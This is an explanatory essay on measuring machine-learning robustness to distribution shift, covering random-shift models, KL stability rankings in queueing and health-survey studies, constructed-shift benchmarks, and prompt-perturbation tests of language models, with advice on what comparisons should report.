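Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann argue that worst-case analysis is often too pessimistic, because a very small shift in the worst direction can overturn a result. They instead treat the shift as random. Their model starts from a baseline of many equally likely outcomes and gives each a random weight, favouring none. Some bad outcomes become more common and others rarer, so the effects on the average largely cancel out.

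The difference is large. If there are K outcomes, a small random shift of ρ nats typically moves the average cost by

standard deviation × √(2ρ/K),

which is the worst-case change divided by √K. For a system whose delays have a standard deviation of 4 minutes, the worst shift of 0.05 nats raises the average by 1.3 minutes. A random shift of that size, spread over 100 equally common kinds of delivery, typically moves it by 0.13 minutes and is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

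In the model, a random shift multiplies the standard error of every average by the same factor, δ, which is 1 when there is no shift. An analyst can estimate δ from averages already known for the population where the system will operate. For each, the analyst calculates how many standard errors the sample average is from the known value, then squares the result. The mean of these squares estimates δ². Another way is to estimate one quantity by several methods that should agree, such as regressions with different sets of control variables. If the estimates differ by more than sampling error can explain, δ is above 1. This works only if the methods use the data in sufficiently different ways.

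Suppose the courier knows the average weight, value, volume and number of items of next year's parcels, and the test averages differ from these by 3, 1, 2 and 2 standard errors. Then δ² is (9 + 1 + 4 + 4)/4 = 4.5, and δ is 2.1. The test's average delay was 2 days, with a standard error of 0.063 over 1,000 parcels. The 95% interval for next year is 2 ± 1.96 × 2.1 × 0.063, or 1.74 to 2.26 days, well below the tolerance of three days. But four averages give only a rough estimate of δ, and the calculation assumes that delays shift in the same random way as weights and values.

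Restricted stability assumes that nothing changes among people with the same characteristics. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) tested a similar assumption on 680 studies at 65 sites, from two projects that repeated the same psychology experiments in many places. It used the full results from one site and only the participants' characteristics from another to predict the result at the other site. The prediction intervals missed the actual result too often, both when they assumed no shift and when they adjusted for characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political views. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming restricted stability.

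On a standardised scale, though, the unexplained part of the shift was usually no larger than the shift in the participants' characteristics, as one would expect if the changes were random. Intervals based on this pattern contained the actual result about as often as intended. Worst-case intervals did too, but they were much wider, even though Jin and colleagues had set the size of the worst case using data that an analyst would not normally have.

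These sites all tried to follow the same procedure, so their differences came from many small accidents. Jin and colleagues warn that the random model may not apply if one study recruits university students and another recruits only middle-aged people. Launching a product in a new country is more like that difference in recruitment than the small accidents between sites. Assuming a shift in the worst direction is also realistic when somebody is pushing that way, such as fraudsters who keep repeating whatever gets past a detector.

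Real shifts can have both a systematic and a random part. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) therefore models a systematic change that analysts can learn from data, such as a hospital's patients being older, and adds random variation around it. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends the random model to shifts over time, but calls its central assumption strong.

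### How prompts to language models shift

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured real shifts in a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They compared English prompts from different periods, places and groups of users, grouping users by how early they started using the service and how often they used it. They measured similarity with MAUVE, a score that is close to 1 when two collections of text are alike. Pairs of random samples from all the English prompts scored 0.96 on average.

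To measure how the shifts affected performance, the researchers trained two copies of each of three small open models. They trained the first copy on prompts and answers from one source, such as an earlier period, and the second on prompts from the same source as the test prompts. GPT-4o then judged which copy gave the better answer.

| What differs between training and test | MAUVE | Mismatched model loses | Mismatched model wins |
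|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Group of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Both the shift and the losses tended to grow with the time between training and test. But across the three comparisons, the size of the shift was a poor guide to the losses. Prompts from different groups of users were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the mismatched model lost twice as often.

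The study's design may be part of the explanation. When it compared periods, the matched model had also trained on earlier months, so the two models had learned from similar data. When it compared user groups, the matched model may have benefited from seeing nearly identical prompts in training. Seegmiller and Preum read a sample and found that heavy users often reused a template. The very low win rates are therefore weak evidence that a model trained on one group of users is useless to another.

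Neither column can be compared directly with a stability, because MAUVE isn't measured in nats and losing to a better-matched model is different from giving an unacceptable answer. To use these shifts as a benchmark, an operator would have to classify the prompts by the core variables of the stability calculation, then measure the KL divergence between the resulting distributions.

### Find out what a detected shift does

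Operators often monitor inputs because they learn the true outcomes late or not at all. A music service that predicts which subscribers will leave, for example, has to wait to see who renews. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why a shift in the inputs doesn't reveal its effect. If the recorded listening time falls, people may be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. But a software fault may instead have replaced some people's listening times with zeros, which doesn't change their risk of leaving.

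Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and estimated the model's F1 score without using the new outcomes. They used reweighting, which assumes that the mix of users changed, and optimal transport, which assumes that the same users' records changed while their outcomes stayed the same. The table gives the average error of each estimate over 30 trials.

| Cause of the shift | Assume no change in F1 | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
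|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Fault records zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked for the cause it assumes, but for the other cause it did worse than assuming no change. When both causes were present, neither method beat that assumption. The cause also determines which kind of stability to use. A fall in listening is a reweighting, which ordinary stability covers, but false zeros alter the records and call for transport stability. Someone who sees only the recorded listening times can't tell which of the two to use.

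Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the shift on old data with known outcomes. If ages are now missing from 60% of records, the operator deletes ages from the old data at the same rate and fills the gaps as the live system does. The operator then reweights the old data to match the current users, using only variables that the fault did not affect, and runs the model on it. In tests on real data with simulated faults, accounting for both the fault and the change in users generally gave better estimates than accounting for only one. The method works only if the operator's records show which faults have occurred and the unaffected variables capture how the users have changed.

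Rerunning the model with one fault removed gives an estimate of how much performance repairing that fault would recover. This can change which fault to repair first, because losing a whole group of inputs may do little harm, while a short delay in updating another group may do a lot.

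## Compare systems, and test the ranking on later data

A stability ranking predicts which systems will hold up best when the data change. To test it, an analyst calculates the ranking first and then checks how the systems perform on later or altered data. Namkoong and colleagues did this for three ways of running a queue and for three classifiers. In both studies, the system with the best average performance was less stable than one with a slightly worse average, and it performed worse than that system after the shift.

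### Three ways to run a queue

The simulated queue has one server and three types of job, each of which takes up about a quarter of the server's time. The cost of a job is the square of the time it spends in the system, multiplied by a weight of 1, 3 or 6. The study compares three policies for choosing the next job:

- First in, first out serves whichever job arrived earliest.
- The generalised c-mu rule works out how fast the cost of each type's oldest job is growing, multiplies that by the speed at which the server finishes such jobs, and picks the highest product. If the server is equally fast with every type, a job of weight 6 that has waited 2 minutes (2 × 6 × 2 = 24) goes ahead of a job of weight 1 that has waited 10 minutes (2 × 1 × 10 = 20).
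- A deep Q-network, here a small neural network, learns by trial and error in the simulator how costly each choice will be in the long run.

Namkoong and colleagues simulated each policy 100,000 times and set the tolerance at 3,720.66, about twice the network's average cost. The last column below comes from the first version of their paper, which used the same tolerance.

| Policy | Average cost | Stability, nats | Stability in the 2022 version |
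|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised c-mu rule | 1,928.72 | 0.212 | 0.236 |
| Deep Q-network | 1,861.79 | 0.157 | 0.225 |
| First in, first out | 2,345.53 | 0.039 | 0.108 |

The c-mu rule costs 3.6% more than the network on average but is more stable. The network's average cost is 1,859 below the tolerance, compared with 1,792 for the c-mu rule, so the network's lower stability must come from a wider spread of costs, with more very high-cost runs.

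To test the ranking, the researchers changed the simulator in five ways: arrivals rose steadily, arrivals jumped suddenly, arrivals rose and fell in a cycle, service slowed steadily, or arrivals rose while service slowed. The c-mu rule kept using the old service rates, as it would if nobody had noticed the change. It was still much more robust than the network, as the ranking had predicted.

The study gives these results only in graphs. Judging by their scales, the highest average cost for any policy was roughly 6,000 when service slowed or arrivals followed a cycle, and roughly 60,000 when arrivals rose and service slowed together. Namkoong and colleagues don't name the shifts for which the ranking was less informative or discuss how first in, first out performed, so it's hard to tell how often the full ranking was right.

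These shifts were also far larger than the ones the scores describe. A stability of 0.212 nats is the size of the smallest shift that raises the average cost to 3,721, not to 60,000. If a run normally has 75 arrivals, which come at random at a constant rate, and that rate rises by half, the shift is 75 × (1.5 × ln 1.5 − 0.5), or 8.1 nats. The simulations therefore tested whether the ranking still held well beyond the point of failure. It did for the top two policies, which is encouraging but doesn't follow from the definition of stability.

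The network's design may also explain the result. The network switches to first in, first out whenever a queue reaches ten jobs, because it cannot be trained on queues of unlimited length. If this fallback stayed on during the tests, the network would mostly have followed first in, first out during congestion, and that was the least stable of the three policies. Training also penalised each wait in proportion to its length, while the test penalises the square of the length, so the network may have learned to give too little weight to long waits. An engineer who knew about the fallback and the training penalty could have guessed that the network would perform badly in a surge.

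The gap between the top two policies is also less certain than you would expect from 100,000 runs. Between the two versions of the paper, the network's average cost changed by less than 1%, but its stability fell by 0.068 nats, which is more than the gap between the network and the c-mu rule in either version (0.011 and 0.055 nats). The network may have been retrained between versions, and this kind of training can give quite different results from one attempt to the next. Training several networks and reporting the stability of each would be a fairer test of the method.

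### Where the queueing ranking reverses

The stability ranking stayed the same at every plotted setting, unlike the rankings by CVaR and the KL worst-case loss. It does change when the tolerance is lowered to 1,900. At that tolerance, the c-mu rule fails even without any shift, so its stability is zero, and only the network's stability is positive.

The graph does not show this because it covers only tolerances from about 3,000 to 4,000. A rough calculation that treats both costs as normally distributed, with spreads chosen to match the published scores, puts the crossing near 2,260. The costs are certainly not normally distributed, so the true crossing could be some distance from that figure. Even so, a firm that could accept only a 10% rise in cost would probably find the network more stable.

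The graphs also cover different ranges of shift. The plotted tolerances correspond to shifts of up to about a quarter of a nat, whereas the shift budgets for the worst-case loss run from 0.001 to 1 nat. Since stability is the inverse of that loss, the two graphs show different stretches of the same curves, and the curves cross only in the longer one. The ranking by stability is steadier because of the range plotted, which is not evidence that stability is the better measure.

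### Three classifiers and a changing survey

The second study uses the National Health Interview Survey, an annual American survey, to predict whether a person on a low income had visited a doctor's office in the previous two weeks. The researchers worked as if it were 2015, with 396 facts about each person and no later data. They trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability; a random forest, which averages many decision trees; and LightGBM, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

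On unseen 2015 data, the error rates were 14.87% for LightGBM, 15.03% for logistic regression and 15.29% for the random forest. The researchers then calculated how far the core variables would have to shift for each error rate to reach about 44%, roughly three times LightGBM's. LightGBM had the lowest error rate but was the least stable model at every tolerance they plotted.

Data from 2016 to 2018 supported this. The other two models stayed about as accurate as before, but LightGBM's accuracy fell sharply. Judging by the graph's scale, it was around 20 or 30% at its lowest, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

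Namkoong and colleagues traced the collapse to one input, the number of home visits by health professionals. LightGBM relied too heavily on this input, whose distribution changed a great deal after 2015. As a result, LightGBM's probabilities changed drastically, while those of the other two models changed only mildly. All three models predicted "yes" when the probability was above 0.5, so a general shift across that threshold could reverse a large share of LightGBM's predictions at once.

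The researchers also used AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a random person who saw a doctor than to a random person who didn't. AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off. LightGBM also did poorly on AUC, but the graph covers only values between about 0.66 and 0.76, so most of the lost accuracy probably came from the cut-off. An analyst who recalibrated the model each year could have recovered much of it.

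The collapse was so large that a change in the core variables alone probably didn't cause it. In the first version of the paper, Namkoong and colleagues give LightGBM a stability of 0.638 nats. If only the core variables had changed, and by less than 0.638 nats, the error rate should have stayed below 44%, apart from errors in estimating the score. It seems to have gone far higher. The core variables may have moved by more than 0.638 nats, which is over four times the benchmark of 0.15 nats for the gap between large American surveys. Or LightGBM's error rate may have changed among people with the same core variables, which restricted stability assumes will not happen. A change in how the survey recorded home visits could have caused either. The study does not measure the shift, so although the ranking correctly put LightGBM last, the model may have failed for a reason the stability measure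 doesn't cover.

The scores in that first version also group the models wrongly.

| Model | Error rate in 2015 | Stability with ten core variables, nats |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 14.87% | 0.638 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 |

The random forest's score is close to LightGBM's and well below that of logistic regression. In later years, however, the random forest performed like logistic regression, and only LightGBM collapsed. An analyst who relied on these scores would have wrongly rejected the random forest. The 2024 version leads with a longer list of core variables and presents the ten-variable result as a limitation. This change was made after the later data had been seen, so the result for the longer list is weaker evidence than a true prediction would be.

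### Stability against the older measures

In the health survey, the quantity each measure was applied to mattered more than the choice of measure. Namkoong and colleagues first applied CVaR and the KL worst-case loss to each model's cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss on single predictions. CVaR ranked LightGBM as much more stable than logistic regression, the opposite of what happened, and the worst-case loss also ranked the models poorly. Both measures ranked the models correctly when applied to the conditional risk.

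Cross-entropy was probably misleading here because it heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A model that gives a probability of 0.1 to what happens has a loss of 2.3, and one that gives it 0.02 has a loss of 3.9. In the 2015 data, logistic regression produced probabilities close to 0 and 1, while LightGBM's were less extreme. Logistic regression's worst losses were therefore larger, but that is weak evidence of whether it would still work a year later. The conditional risk instead reflects where each model's errors are concentrated, and LightGBM's were concentrated among the kinds of people who could become more common.

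The comparison doesn't show that stability predicts better than the older measures, because stability was given a better cost function. On cross-entropy, stability would have misranked the models wherever the worst-case loss did, since each is the inverse of the other. A fairer comparison would give every measure the same cost function and matching settings. CVaR's agreement is more informative, because CVaR follows a different curve and could have ranked the models differently.

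Stability beat the plain average in both studies. The average favoured the network and LightGBM, and both did worse than a rival after the shift. But random guessing would order the network and the c-mu rule correctly half the time and pick the classifier that collapsed a third of the time, so it would get both right one time in six. Both studies are also small and were done by the people who developed the measure, so they are a reason to try it but not enough evidence to rely on it.

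### Testing on collected or constructed shifts

Many researchers skip the calculation and test systems directly on data that differ from the training data. They may collect such data from other places or periods, or create a shift by splitting existing data unevenly. Yu and colleagues describe both methods. WILDS, one of the best-known collections of such data, has ten tasks, ranging from analyzing satellite images to completing code.

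A direct test includes changes that stability leaves out, such as new kinds of input. It also shows what happens when the same inputs start to have different outcomes. According to Yu and colleagues, this second kind of change is common in tabular data like the health survey, often because nobody recorded an important variable, whereas changes in the inputs dominate in images and text. Restricted stability assumes that outcomes given the core variables stay the same, so it is weakest on tabular data, where core variables are easiest to list.

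Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) constructed three shifts in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* to test models that predict where vehicles will drive. They started with about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes and, for each shift, held out 15% that were unusual in one respect. For the first, they held out the scenes with the largest number of irrelevant road users, then removed those road users. They held out the most dangerous scenes for the second and scenes with distinctive road layouts for the third. For each shift, they trained four established models and a naive one whose only input is the vehicle's own past path.

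Their quality score compares a model's errors with the naive model's, so a score of 2 means roughly that the naive model's errors are twice as large. Their stability score divides a model's errors without a shift by its errors in the shifted test, which differs from the definition of stability used here. The table gives the average of each score over the three tests.

| Model | Quality | Errors without a shift ÷ errors with it |
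|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The two rankings are nearly opposite. The naive model has the best score in the last column because its error is already large without a shift. Its predicted final position is then more than 10 metres out, compared with 2.3 metres for Wayformer. Using the same tolerance for every model avoids this problem. If users accept an average error of 4 metres, the naive model fails before any shift, so its stability is zero, while Wayformer's average error stayed below 3 metres in all three held-out sets.

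The ranking here also depends on the measure used. Wayformer predicted positions best, but AutoBot's predicted paths led to the fewest collisions, and the three larger models did worse on collisions than the naive one. Navarro and colleagues also trained each model only once per test and attributed all differences to the shift. One run can't support this, because two runs on the same data may differ by chance.

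*Mitigating Model Drift in Developing Economies Using Synthetic Data and Outliers* (2025) proposes dividing a model's loss of performance by the measured size of the shift, so that a model gets more credit for withstanding a larger shift. But larger shifts don't always do more harm. When the courier prints more of its labels in red, the shift measures 1.76 nats but can't affect a program that ignores colour. The program would still get credit for withstanding it.

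Constructed shifts cover only the directions their designers thought of, three in this case. Yu and colleagues doubt that dividing data by a ready-made label, such as place or image style, simulates real conditions well, since other divisions of the same data may produce larger and harder shifts. The stability calculation searches all the allowed reweightings, including ones nobody had in mind. It also needs no new data, which is useful because collecting data from many places is often too expensive, as Subbaswamy and colleagues point out. An analyst who can also collect shifted data should calculate the ranking before looking at it, because a disagreement between the two then shows that the real change was of a kind the calculation left out.

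### Newer tests with language models

Recent work on language models mostly measures the effect of changing the prompts. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* tested four older models on 100 school mathematics problems, expanded into 4,473 altered versions. The scores below give more weight to answers where the text had changed more.

| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
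|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| Misspellings and other noise | 99% | 94% | 85% | 47% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 97% | 95% | 68% | 73% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87% | 74% | 69% | 56% |
| Problem made unanswerable | 70% | 66% | 71% | 77% |

GPT-4o mini does far better than Phi-4-mini on noisy text but worse when the problem contains irrelevant sentences. The model with the lowest ordinary accuracy does best on unanswerable problems, where the right response is to point out the impossible premise. It did so 47% of the time, while the other three did so only 7 or 8% of the time and usually calculated an answer anyway. A single robustness ranking of the four models would not show that their order changes with the type of shift.

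Rewording the questions in a test can be enough to change how models rank. *Position* (2025), a paper that calls for a theory of capability behind AI evaluations, tested seven small open models on eight tasks, with 20 natural rewordings of each question. Accuracy on the original wording differed systematically from accuracy across the rewordings, in a direction that depended on the model and the task. A model could therefore rank higher on the published questions than on equivalent ones.

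Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, come closer to calculating the stability of a ranking. They place every question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and ask when a different mix of difficulties could make two models swap places. Suppose the gap between the models' success rates changes by at most L per unit of difficulty. Moving from one mix to another can then change the average gap by at most

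L × W₁,

where W₁ is the average distance that questions have to move along the scale. If the observed gap is larger than this, the models keep their order. For example, with a gap of 4 percentage points and an L of 0.5, no change in the mix smaller than 0.08 can reverse the ranking. This is the earlier idea of using the difference between two systems as the cost and zero as the tolerance, but with a transport distance in place of KL divergence.

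Sun and colleagues measured how far 25 benchmarks are from an even spread of difficulty. The distance is 0.164 for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 0.036 for CORE-Bench Hard, a set of tasks for AI agents. With the gap and L above, moving to an even spread could reverse a ranking on MATH-500 but not on CORE-Bench Hard. Analysts would have to estimate L for each pair of models.

Their difficulty estimates can also hide changes in ranking. Their statistical model gives each language model one ability level and each question one difficulty level, so the abler model is more likely to succeed at every difficulty. If that were exactly true, no change in the mix of questions could reverse a ranking. Reversals depend on real models departing from this pattern, such as by being strong on hard algebra but weak on easy geometry, and a single difficulty scale averages over these differences.

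They also found wide gaps in the scale. A 50-task version of SWE-bench, a test of software agents, has no tasks in a stretch covering 15% of the range. They prove that a change in performance confined to such a gap can go unnoticed however often testers repeat the benchmark. Reweighting would not reveal it either, because the gap contains no cases to give more weight to.

These three papers show that the rankings of language models change with the prompts. Unlike the queueing and health studies, they don't calculate KL stability first and then compare the ranking with results after a shift, so they don't show whether stability would have predicted the changes. An operator with dated records could test this by ranking several models by stability on one quarter's prompts, with the core variables fixed in advance, and checking the ranking against the next quarter's failures.

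### What to report

A published comparison should give readers enough detail to judge whether the ranking applies to their own use. It should state:

- **The cost, the unit and the tolerance.** The report should explain who chose the tolerance and why, and use the same one for every system. "Twice the best average" is a convention, and users may well want to withdraw a system long before then.
- **What may change.** The report should list the core variables, say when the analyst chose them, and give the results for every other list the analyst tried. In the health survey, a different list changed how far apart two models appeared.
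- **The average cost beside the stability.** Readers can then see what they would give up for the more stable system. In the queueing test, it was 3.6% in ordinary conditions.
- **The uncertainty.** Each score needs a standard error and an effective sample size. If training involves chance, the report should give scores for several training runs.
- **The whole curve.** It should start at the lowest average cost of any system and mark every tolerance at which the ranking changes. For the queue, the curve would start at 1,861.79 instead of 3,000.
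- **The nearest failing distribution of each system.** The report should describe it in terms that users recognise, such as "medical prompts rise from 5% to 29%", because two systems with similar scores may fail under quite different conditions.
- **What happened later.** If later data exist, the report should give every system's results on them and the size of the actual shift in nats, measured on the same core variables. It should name the cases in which the ranking was wrong as well as those in which it was right.
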